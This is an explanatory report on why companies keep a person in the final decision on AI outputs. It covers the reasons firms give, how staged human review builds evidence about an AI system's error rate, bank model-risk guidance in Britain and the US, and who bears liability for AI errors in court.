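# Why companies keep humans in the final decision on AI outputs

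## What reasons do companies give?

Many companies let AI score an application, draft a document or recommend an action, but leave the final decision to a person. The final decision is the act that gives an outcome effect, such as approving a loan, denying an insurance claim or signing a report. Companies tend to keep a person in that role where an error would be costly, unlawful or embarrassing, for example in health care or corporate lending. They give different reasons for doing so, and not all of them depend on the AI making mistakes.

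In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was constraining the use of AI at the firms it regulates: one for challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one for global systemically important banks, and one for insurers. Second-line risk functions, which check the risks taken by a firm's business units, were still cautious about AI, and this could delay new systems. The Bank said the caution might be because firms were short of people who understood the complex, fast-moving technology, and because they wanted to be able to show comprehensively that they met supervisors' expectations.

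Neither cause implies that the firms think a person would decide a given case better than the software. The firms had trouble proving how their models reach outputs, rather than with a particular rule. They supported the existing framework, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI regulation. A risk officer who cannot show how a model turns inputs into outputs can at least show that an employee approved each output, which may be part of why firms keep the employee there.

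The roundtables are weak evidence, however. The Bank did not say how many people took part, and the participants were speaking to their own supervisor, with the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury observing. Human review came up only briefly, as a concept that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps rather than just producing a score or a text) had begun to strain. Surveys and interviews with the people who use or build the systems give more direct answers.

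### Accuracy

Accuracy is the reason companies give most readily. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) presents research by the trade publication CIO.com, with PwC's UK firm, on companies that keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves an AI output before it takes effect. Of the leaders who took part, 53% named accuracy as the outcome that human involvement had improved most, 19% named customer outcomes, and 11% named operational resilience. PwC published no sample size, and the research recorded leaders' beliefs about their own controls without comparing error counts with and without a reviewer.

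Finance chiefs give a similar answer. *Agentic AI is handling more finance work*, a February 2026 article in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a survey of 100 chief financial officers at companies with annual revenue between $50 million and $500 million. Two-thirds said that human oversight of AI agents was extremely or very critical to accuracy, and 86% said their finance team had encountered inaccurate or invented data while using AI. Even so, 79% said that agents already handled at least a quarter of their accounting and finance workload.

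Wakefield Research conducted the survey for Maximor AI, a technology vendor, according to CFO Dive. The publication also reports that 97% of the finance chiefs surveyed consider human oversight critical and that only 14% completely trust AI to deliver accurate accounting data. Both figures depend on how the answers are grouped. The 97% includes 30% who chose "somewhat critical", and the 14% leaves out another 41% who mostly trust the technology. With 100 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

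A larger survey of accountants, which the trade press covered in 2026, also comes from a seller. Caseware, which makes AI-powered audit software, paid the market research firm IDC to survey 1,005 directors, executives and partners, and reported the results in a press release, *New Research Shows Two-Thirds of Audit and Accounting Professionals Actively Embrace AI* (2026). About 40% of them worked in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. About 64% said that auditors should always have to validate AI outputs when they rely on them in professional judgments. That figure measures opinion about what the profession should do, so it doesn't show how many firms do it. The published breakdown also has overlapping size bands (101–500 and 250–499 employees), which is a reason to doubt the finer detail.

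Some companies keep human reviewers because they have no automated test of whether an output is accurate. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners responsible for 86 AI agents in pilot or live use, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 31 practitioners who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs. According to the interviews, a coding agent's work can be compiled and tested within minutes, but most business tasks have no such check. One team, whose agent prepares requests for insurers to approve treatment, learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

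*Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study in the British public sector, reports that a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different from what she had assessed. A colleague said that if she had not read it, the person concerned might not have received the right care plan.

### Compliance

Firms that cite compliance tend to restrict only certain actions. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* reports that none of the finance chiefs in its survey would give AI agents unrestricted access to company data and permission to execute transactions, and that only 8.3% would accept even moderate autonomy. Most wanted agents to prepare the analysis and people to approve any step that moved money or created regulatory risk. The survey is probably the one that PYMNTS (2025) describes elsewhere,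 a July 2025 telephone poll of 60 chief financial officers at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, in which case 8.3% would be five people.

"Compliance" covers two different situations. In the first, the law requires a human to decide. One participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), another set of industry interviews, works in defence surveillance under a national law that makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, so the system could not act under human monitoring alone, however much the technology improved. The British banks and insurers described the second situation, in which no rule requires a human approver but the firm wants something it can show to a supervisor. Better testing and monitoring could satisfy a supervisor in that situation, and several participants at the Bank's roundtables thought risk management should move in that direction.

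### Liability and reputation

Professionals who sign their own work have a more personal reason, because they can be held responsible for its errors. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States: six from medicine, four from journalism, four from public health and welfare, and two from law. Some were practitioners and others were researchers who had worked closely with them. When deciding whether to use an AI tool, they considered lawsuits, the loss of a professional licence and damage to their credibility. One of the legal interviewees said that some AI vendors now offer to compensate law firms for losses caused by a chatbot's errors, but that the client still holds the lawyer solely responsible. An interviewee from medicine said that clinicians carry expensive malpractice insurance and algorithms do not, and did not want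 to take instructions from a model "unless they're going to take the liability away".

Uncertainty about who would be held responsible makes this worse. Interviewees could not say whether a court would blame the developer, the hospital that bought the system or the doctor who made the final decision, so professionals have good reason to assume they would be blamed. One interviewee said judges had a similar worry, that a wrong decision based on an AI tool could become a political liability when they next ran for office.

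Another remark in the study helps explain why an AI error can be worse for an organisation than an identical human one. "If the algorithm makes a mistake, it is harder to explain", said an interviewee who worked on public services. When a person makes a mistake, the organisation can give a familiar explanation, such as that someone failed to do their due diligence. Having a person approve the AI's output lets the organisation explain an error in the same way.

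Yu and colleagues asked why individuals do or do not consult AI, not why their employers reserve the final decision for a person. A likely reason is easy to infer, though, since someone who will have to answer for an outcome will want control over it. A software engineer in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers, made this link directly: "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

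Companies express a similar worry in their annual reports. The Conference Board's *AI risks disclosure 2025* found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in filings made by mid-August 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The number rose steeply in finance (from 14 companies to 63) and health care (from 5 to 47). Vien (2025) reported in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* that reputation was the leading concern. Brian Campbell of the Conference Board told Carrier Management (2025) that a single unsafe output or biased decision could spread quickly and provoke a backlash from customers, investors and regulators in a way that traditional failures rarely do.

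Andrew Lee, a lawyer, writes in *What Corporate America Fears About AI* that companies draft the risk factors in their filings defensively, and often with their peers' wording in mind. The sixfold rise in two years therefore probably reflects some copying as well as alarm. Listing AI as a reputational risk also doesn't show that a company keeps people in the final decision because of that risk.

### Customers and staff

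Companies' public statements emphasize trust and human warmth. The German insurer Allianz, for example, has said a lot about this. Its *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, in which seven AI agents handle simple claims, from checking coverage to looking for fraud, and a person makes the final payout decision. The company says this keeps fairness and empathy central to every decision. When Allianz announced a partnership with the AI developer Anthropic in January 2026, it said employees would take over sensitive or very complex cases so that customers would be treated with empathy. For Insurance Copilot, a tool that supports claims handlers, Allianz gives accountability as the reason skilled professionals must decide on coverage and payouts.

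Allianz does not require a human decision on every claim. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, and cases went to a human expert when the system was uncertain. Fairness and empathy apply to pet claims too, so these stated values may be sincere, but they do not predict where Allianz keeps a human in the decision. Pet claims seem to differ from the others because they are numerous and simple and the system can flag uncertain cases.

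Staff acceptance matters as well as customer acceptance. Participants in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* were most comfortable with AI when they could treat it as a tool whose outputs they were free to filter or override. Clinicians hold similar views. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, including six physicians whose systems suggested diagnoses or flagged abnormalities. One radiologist called the human "still the gold standard" and described the AI as in the background and still being integrated into the work. A health care chief information officer told PwC that strong governance helped build trust with both clinicians and the public.

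People who formally hold the final decision do not always feel that they hold it in practice. A recruiting director in the study by Lee and colleagues said that the AI's recommendation had become the starting point, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team. An employer can win staff over by promising that people will decide, and then make it awkward for them to disagree with the AI.

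### An unproven system

Many people who defend human review see it as a temporary stage. An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* thought that people always needed to be in the loop at the start, but that a company could "incrementally release the human" as it gained confidence. Others in the study expected the same shift, with people eventually monitoring the system and stepping in when necessary. PYMNTS (2025) found in December 2025 that finance chiefs were similarly willing to widen AI's role in analytical work, but much less willing when a task was complex, involved several systems or carried external risk.

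Companies have doubts about their staff as well as about AI. In PwC's research, 92% of IT leaders were highly confident that they could override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood the technology's limits. Among the industry interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), ten raised the risks of automating too much and eight wanted human checks at certain points, but two worried that human reviewers would bring in their own biases. A firm that lacks AI expertise has trouble validating a system (testing whether it performs well enough for its intended use), and the same shortage affects the people it appoints to review the outputs.

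### Interests behind the answers

The reasons people give closely match their jobs. Bank risk teams talk about showing compliance, doctors and lawyers about malpractice, finance chiefs about wrong numbers, and a company's communications department about empathy. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 38% of builders ranked technical performance as their top challenge, while 17% ranked compliance first and 3% governance. So a survey's ranking of reasons depends a good deal on who was asked. PwC's 53% for accuracy comes from research among IT leaders, and a poll of general counsels might well have put liability first.

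Some of the companies publishing these surveys have a financial interest in the results. PwC sells advice on AI governance. Caseware sells audit software that it presents as trustworthy, and a second Caseware release, *AI Is Reshaping Audit and Accounting* (2026), reports that 55% of audit leaders would give up some AI performance for stronger security or safety. BDO, an audit firm that charges clients for its staff's work, announced its own survey under a headline saying that AI cannot replace the human element. This doesn't make the numbers false, and academic researchers with no product to sell heard the same worries about errors and liability in their interviews. But the sponsored surveys mostly ask whether oversight is important, and almost everyone says yes, so they are weak evidence on why companies keep oversight or what would lead them to drop it.

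Respondents have little reason to volunteer some motives, such as defending their professional standing. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that 88% of respondents in the Caseware study saw at least some risk that AI would undermine professional judgment, and 48% thought it could erode public trust in auditors, against 44% who did not. An auditor who insists on validating every AI output may be protecting the public, but the same rule protects auditors' fees and the need for auditors, and the survey results don't distinguish between these motives. A participant in the study by Yu and colleagues expressed a milder version of this, admitting to a bias, perhaps from schooling, towards writing everything personally. None of these studies provides direct evidence that firms keep human decisions to save jobs. The two leading motives for adopting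 agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues suggest otherwise, with 80% of the practitioners citing higher productivity and 72% citing a cut in the hours that people spend on tasks.

The other motive is having someone to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that the human in the loop moves responsibility from a system's supplier to its user. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not take, the blame falls on the nurse whose job was to catch the error. The paper uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Experiments suggest that observers do shift blame to the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people attributed more responsibility for a morally bad outcome to a person who had worked with an AI than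 to one who had worked with another human.

That shows that a human reviewer can attract blame, but not that companies appoint reviewers for that purpose. Lee and colleagues interviewed loan staff who had to face customers after underwriting software had approved or refused their loans. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it", one banker said. An institution that wants a person to answer to customers for a bad outcome can therefore have one without letting that person decide anything. If blame were the only motive, a company would not need to pay for real review.

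### What better AI would change

Only some of these reasons depend on the AI being wrong too often. The table sorts them by inference from the logic of each reason, because a respondent who calls oversight "critical" has not said under what conditions it would stop being critical.

| Reason for a human final decision | Effect of more accurate AI | What else could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Weakens it, if the firm can measure the improvement | Fast, reliable automated checks |
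| Lack of confidence in a new system | Weakens it slowly, as a record builds up | Staff who understand the system |
| Compliance: the law requires a person | None | A change in the law |
| Compliance: the firm wants to show control | Weakens it somewhat | Testing and monitoring that supervisors accept |
| Liability | Fewer claims, but someone still answers for each | Clear rules or contracts that move the liability |
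| Reputation | Fewer incidents, each perhaps harder to excuse | Public familiarity with AI errors |
| Customer trust and empathy | Little | Customers who prefer speed |
| Staff acceptance and professional status | Little, or the reverse of what one would expect | New roles that staff value |
| Someone to blame | None | Rules that hold the firm or supplier responsible |

Accuracy seems to be the reason most likely to weaken as models improve, but a firm cannot act on an improvement until it can see it. The insurance-approval team in the study by Pan and colleagues would wait just as long for feedback on a better model as on a worse one. Some teams also found that a newer model broke workflows they had tuned to its predecessor, so they kept the old one running alongside it. Firms therefore do not automatically extend their trust in one model to a more capable successor. Participants at the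 Bank of England's roundtables also thought that the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, was becoming untenable as models grew more complex. Progress could thus make accuracy a weaker reason for human review and unfamiliarity with the models a stronger one.

Staff may become less willing to accept an AI tool's decisions as the tool improves. A tool that matches an experienced auditor threatens the auditor's standing in a way that a weak tool does not, which gives the auditor a stronger motive to insist on making the final decision.

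Liability and accountability will still matter as AI improves, but they do not necessarily require a person to decide every case. Final accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, whoever or whatever decided it, and an executive can carry that duty for a system that settles thousands of claims without anyone's approval. Companies often treat being accountable and approving each case as the same thing. In Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, says that "ultimate responsibility always rests" with a claims professional, who also authorises each Nemo payout. The half of German pet claims that Allianz settles automatically have no such professional, but the company presumably still answers for them. The accountability argument supports having an identifiable person who answers for the outcome, but whether that person should also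 review each case depends on whether the review improves the outcome.

Another reason doesn't appear in the surveys but may be the most durable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises 2020 work by the economist Susan Athey and co-authors on who should have the authority to decide. Employees often know, or could find out, things that are missing from the data, such as a customer's unusual circumstances. Finding out takes effort, which they make because their decision counts. If the AI usually decides, they lose that incentive and stop looking. A company may therefore do better to leave the decision with people, or even to limit its investment in making the AI more reliable, even though the AI predicts better. This argument applies only where the extra information is worth more than the accuracy the company gives up, which is more plausible for a complicated commercial loan than for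 a vet's bill. In such cases, an increase in the AI's accuracy isn't enough on its own to justify handing over the decision.

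## How does human review help a company test an AI system and come to trust it?

When a company has people review an AI system's outputs because the system is unproven, their reviews also test the system. Each output an employee accepts or changes adds to a record that can help the company decide whether the software is ready to act alone. The company can then withdraw human approval in stages. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, for example, physicians approve an initial batch of renewals in each drug class before the software issues any on its own.

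### From past cases to spot checks

A team usually starts by running the system on cases the company has already settled and comparing the outputs with what turned out to be right. The team counts serious errors separately from trivial ones and breaks the results down by type of case, because a good average can hide poor results for, say, self-employed applicants. If the error rate is below a limit the company set beforehand, the system can move on to live cases.

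Good results on past cases are not enough to justify relying on an AI system. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, discussed this with firms in October 2025. In slides for the meeting, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), officials observed that firms often test models on clean, well-prepared data and then use them in much messier conditions, so the test results are too optimistic. The standard precaution is to hold back part of the data for testing, but this fails if the whole dataset doesn't represent the customers the bank will serve.

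The next step, often called shadow mode, is to run the system alongside staff, who decide new cases as usual without seeing the AI's answers. The company measures how often the two agree, and a senior colleague works out which was right when they disagree. Staff make mistakes too, so agreement with them is not the same as accuracy. The system can move to the next stage if it was rarely wrong in these disagreements, made no serious errors, and ran long enough to handle some unusual cases.

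The system then shows its recommendations to employees, who must approve every output before it takes effect. The company tracks how often and why employees override the system, how long they spend on each case, and what happens afterwards, such as complaints, successful appeals or missed repayments. This stage can also expose problems that a silent run cannot, such as a confusing screen or staff who approve everything within seconds.

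If the software builds a long record without serious errors, the company may let it approve low-risk cases automatically. These are usually common types of case that involve small sums and where the company could reverse a mistake. The record has to come from the same types of case, since thousands of correct decisions on vet's bills are little evidence that the software can handle claims for house fires. An insurer might also let the software pay small claims but send every refusal to a person, because a small overpayment costs little and a wrongful refusal can lead to a lawsuit.

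Finally, employees check a sample of the automated decisions after they take effect. The sample needs to be random, because staff who look only at complaints will miss errors in the customer's favour and errors affecting customers who never complain. When the error rate in the sample rises above the limit, the company brings back human approval or switches to another system. The PRA suggested that banks approve fallback models in advance, because an AI model can deteriorate too abruptly to repair in time.

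### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a system gets a fraction *p* of cases wrong and the errors are independent, so one error does not make another more likely. The probability of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If the true error rate were above this bound, *n* cases would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time.

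| Independent cases with no error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 50 cases per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 5 days |
| 300 | 1% | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 600 days |

These figures assume that the review finds no errors. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a company that finds one needs about 475 cases, rather than 300, to support a claim of "below 1%". Requiring zero errors can also lead a company to reject an acceptable system. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error.

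The figures also assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean cases support only the claim that the error rate is below 2%. The bound applies to the average error rate across all the cases in the test. If one applicant in 20 is self-employed, 3,000 clean cases include only 150 self-employed applicants, and the bound for them is 2%. Similar cases also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. Three hundred invoices in the same format from the same supplier may amount to little more than one test repeated 300 times.

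The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error can do. At 100,000 decisions a year, a rate of 0.1% means 100 errors, which a company may tolerate if the software misfiles invoices but not if it overlooks dangerous drug interactions. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000, a company needs 30,000 cases without an error. Reviewing 50 cases each working day would take more than two years, and at five minutes per case it would take 2,500 hours of staff time. Companies therefore keep people reviewing decisions for a long time when errors are rare but serious, even if the system has not yet made one.

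Matt Pearce of i2c, which sells payment technology, expects people to keep reviewing high-stakes exceptions for another three to five years, according to PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026). That is one vendor's forecast, and the time will probably vary a lot between firms because they handle different numbers of cases. A card issuer with a million similar cases a year sees 30,000 of them in less than two weeks, while a small commercial lender may never see that many.

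Spot checks have the same limits. If a company automates 100,000 decisions a year, checks a random 2,000 and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.15%, or 150 errors a year. If 50 of the 100,000 decisions contained serious errors, the sample would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

### Why an update can restart the count

A clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) calls for banks to retest a model after any material change, and to compare the old and new outputs with what actually happened. This includes models that have changed materially over time by adjusting themselves to new data. In the October 2025 slides, the regulator advised banks to track small changes as well, because they can add up, and thought that checking a self-adjusting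 model every six months might not be often enough.

Companies that buy their AI do not always control when it changes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that in February 2026, members of the consortium, which the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. If a supplier updates its model every three months, a company with 50 cases a day will see only about 3,000 cases per version. If the company restarted its count with each version, it could never support a claim much stronger than "the error rate is below 0.1%".

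The company can still use some of its earlier work, however, by running the new version on the old cases and having people review only those where the answer has changed. If the update changes 2% of 3,000 answers, people review 60 cases. This works well for scores and yes-or-no decisions but badly for drafted text, where the wording may change in almost every case without affecting whether the draft is right. Old cases also can't show how the new version will handle a type of case the company has never seen.

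### Routing by confidence

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and a company can use the score to decide which cases a person should review, much as Allianz does with pet insurance claims. This depends on the scores being well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 99% of outputs with a score of 99% are right.

Suppose a company has 10,000 cases a month and automates the 6,000 that score 99% or higher. If the scores are well calibrated, it should expect no more than about 60 errors among them. If only 96% of those 6,000 are actually correct, there will be 240 errors, and no employee will see them because high-scoring cases skip review.

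To reveal the problem, the company also has to send reviewers a random sample of the high-scoring cases that are automated. The other 4,000 cases are the ones the system marked as doubtful, so their error rate doesn't show how accurate the automated decisions are. A sample of 300 high-scoring cases would contain about 12 errors if accuracy were 96% and about three if it were 99%, so even a fairly small sample would probably expose a gap this large.

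Bad calibration is sometimes easy to correct. If the system is right more often on cases with higher scores, the company can raise the threshold or replace each score with the accuracy reviewers have measured at that level. Neither remedy works if the system gives high scores to wrong answers on a new type of case. Calibration can also go out of date when a recession or a new product changes who applies. A company using a generative model (one that produces text or other content) needs to be especially careful about where the score comes from. A chatbot's statement that it is 95% sure is part of the text it generates, and may have little to do with how often it is right.

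Explanations can also mislead reviewers. Banks commonly use techniques such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned in its slides that these techniques can rank the inputs wrongly because they assume the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. If an explanation gives a sensible but incorrect reason for refusing a loan, the loan officer may approve a refusal that needed closer review.

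### Why review data mislead

An override shows that a reviewer disagreed with the AI, but the AI may still have been right. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Reviewers correct 20 of them but also change 30 outputs that were right. The company records 50 overrides, a rate of 5%, the same as the AI's true error rate. But 30 of the AI's errors remain and the reviewers have added 30 more, so the company ends up with 60 wrong decisions instead of 50.

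US supervisors addressed part of this problem in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance to banks on models. The version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, OCC (2011), told banks to analyse why staff overrode a model and whether the overrides improved the results. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently did better than the model, were often a sign that the model needed revising.

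A low override rate is harder to interpret. The AI may be accurate, or reviewers may have stopped checking its outputs or find it awkward to disagree, as the recruiting director in the study by Lee and colleagues described. Incentives also affect which outputs reviewers override. The OCC noted that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer with a sales target has more reason to question refusals than approvals, which would make the model look stricter than it is.

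Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer are not an independent check on it. If the software reads an applicant's income as £52,000 and the reviewer checks the payslip expecting that figure, their agreement is weaker evidence than if the reviewer had read the payslip first. The OCC similarly warned that a close match between two models counts in the model's favour but can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". A company can measure accuracy better by giving some cases to a second employee who cannot see the AI's output. This in effect continues the silent stage on a small scale, and the company has to pay for the extra work.

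Some errors never come to light. A lender learns whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If it approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 3% of those 7,000 default, it still doesn't know how many of the other 3,000 would have defaulted. Human review does not provide this missing information, because a reviewer who confirms a rejection produces no evidence that the rejection was right.

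When a reviewer overturns a refusal, the lender does find out whether the applicant repays. But reviewers choose applicants who look promising, so these applicants will probably repay more often than the remaining rejected applicants would have. Lenders can get better evidence by approving a few randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off and accepting the extra defaults. They can also check in credit bureau records whether people they turned down repaid loans from other lenders, though those loans may have had different terms.

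Results for approved loans can also be slow to arrive. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter for SR 11-7, says that the timing of comparisons between predictions and outcomes should match the period that a model forecasts. If a model predicts default within 12 months, the bank has to wait a year to check each prediction, and by then it may have replaced the model.

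### What supervisors ask of banks

Banks call their rules and routines for approving, testing and monitoring models "model risk management". In Britain the main text is SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and covers banks, building societies and some investment firms that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under its five principles, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects these firms to:

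- keep an inventory of their models and rank them by risk
- make the board and a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk
- test models during development and use
- have people independent of the developers validate them
- have a plan for models that underperform.

The board is also supposed to set limits for acceptable performance and errors, which gives the firm a standard for deciding when a system can move to the next stage. A firm that buys a model must make sure someone has validated it to the firm's own standards, and must then monitor it using the firm's own results. None of the five principles requires a person to approve each output. The senior manager answers for how the firm manages its models and may never see an individual case. The Prudential Regulation Authority amended SS1/23 in April 2026, but its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show a change to only one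 paragraph, about firms applying to use their own capital models.

American supervisors made much larger changes that month. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies said they wanted to tailor the guidance more closely to each bank's size, complexity and risks.

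| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those under Federal Reserve or OCC supervision, allowing for size and model use | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are excluded |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
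| Who validates | Generally people with no role in developing or using the model | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Where validation isn't feasible, with other controls to compensate | Also for an urgent business need, with appropriate controls |
| Overrides | Banks should analyse the reasons and the results | No passage on them |

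SR 26-2 keeps the basic tests, including comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it in use. It also keeps the principle that the experts who challenge a model should be independent enough to stay objective. But the agencies state that the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. A large American bank therefore has more freedom than before to decide how much evidence it needs before it reduces human review.

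SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A footnote describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. The agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

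SS1/23 has no such exclusion, and its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, such as text. A British bank that uses a chatbot to draft credit assessments may therefore have to validate it under the same principles as its other models, while an American bank has to work out its own approach.

### Why generative AI is harder to validate

In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI consortium discussed why generative AI is difficult to fit into these frameworks. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) list outputs that vary unpredictably, suppliers that disclose little about their models, and systems made of many connected parts.

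Each of these weakens the evidence from a clean record. If the same question can produce different answers, one correct answer does not guarantee that the next will be correct, so the company has to run each test case several times. If the supplier discloses little, the company may not know what data the model was trained on or whether that data included the test cases. A typical system combines a language model with written instructions and a document search tool. Suppliers can update these separately, and a change to any of them can alter the results, so consortium members recommended testing the whole system as well as its parts.

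The members also said that banks often class generative systems as high risk under SS1/23, which can make it hard to keep controls proportionate to the use. A tool that summarises internal meetings might then face controls similar to those for one that helps decide on loans. They suggested that banks should consider mitigating factors, such as clear limits on what a system may do. One member questioned whether complexity alone should determine the risk rating, since banks have long experience of complex models.

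Some banks lack the basic records they would need to decide when to reduce human review. In October 2025, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman (2025) held a discussion with heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies and found gaps in how they listed, monitored and validated AI models. That same month, the Prudential Regulation Authority described cases in which a firm's policy rated all AI models as at least medium complexity but its inventory listed some as low. The regulator also found that firms generally based how often they monitored a model on its risk, but didn't set numerical limits in their policies. Without such limits, a bank may find it hard to say what result would justify less human review.

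With AI agents, errors can also build up over several steps. If an agent takes ten steps and independently gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the task correctly only about 90% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final result may not be able to tell which step went wrong, or that any did. At the consortium's February meeting, which the Bank of England also summarised, one member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor the parts of a system in real time, rather than just its outputs.

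By June, members were saying that having a person in the loop might not be practical everywhere, and they suggested making more use of exercises in which a firm feeds a system unusual or unexpected data. Such an exercise could reveal in an afternoon a failure that might take years to appear in ordinary use. But it cannot show how often the failure would happen, so a company would still need many real cases to estimate the error rate.

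## Who answers for a wrong decision, in court and in public?

A company is generally liable for harm its AI systems cause, whether or not an employee approved the output. A court cannot order software to pay damages, so a claimant has to sue a person or an organisation, usually the company that used the system. Employing a reviewer can still affect the company's chances of winning and which person gets blamed.

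### Liability without a reviewer

In the best-known example, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that stated this rule. Moffatt bought two tickets, claimed within the 90 days and kept pressing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not give a refund.

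British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to tribunal member Christopher Rivers, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. A decision signed by a named person can still contain mistakes, and Rivers made two C$10 arithmetic errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The fares and taxes he listed would give damages of C$670.88.

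The ruling carries little formal weight because it was not a court decision, as Business Law Today noted, and Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. But lawyers in England have reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on harm caused by AI. According to *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce reasoned that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm a system caused by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

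Since January 2026, California's civil code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). Defendants may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. A supplier could therefore argue that the employee who reviewed and approved the output shared the blame.

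### What a reviewer changes in court

A reviewer helps most against a claim of negligence, in which the claimant has to show that the company did not take reasonable care. According to Freshfields, such a claim would depend largely on how closely the company supervised the system and how closely it should have. A company that had a competent employee examine each output has some evidence of care. If the employee wrote down reasons, the company can also explain the decision to a judge. The employee may also prevent a claim by catching the error.

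However, these advantages depend on a real review. The claimant's lawyers can ask for the same records, and a log showing that an employee approved 400 refusals in an hour would help the claimant more than the company. If a reviewer noticed a problem and approved the output anyway, the company would probably be worse off than if nobody had looked.

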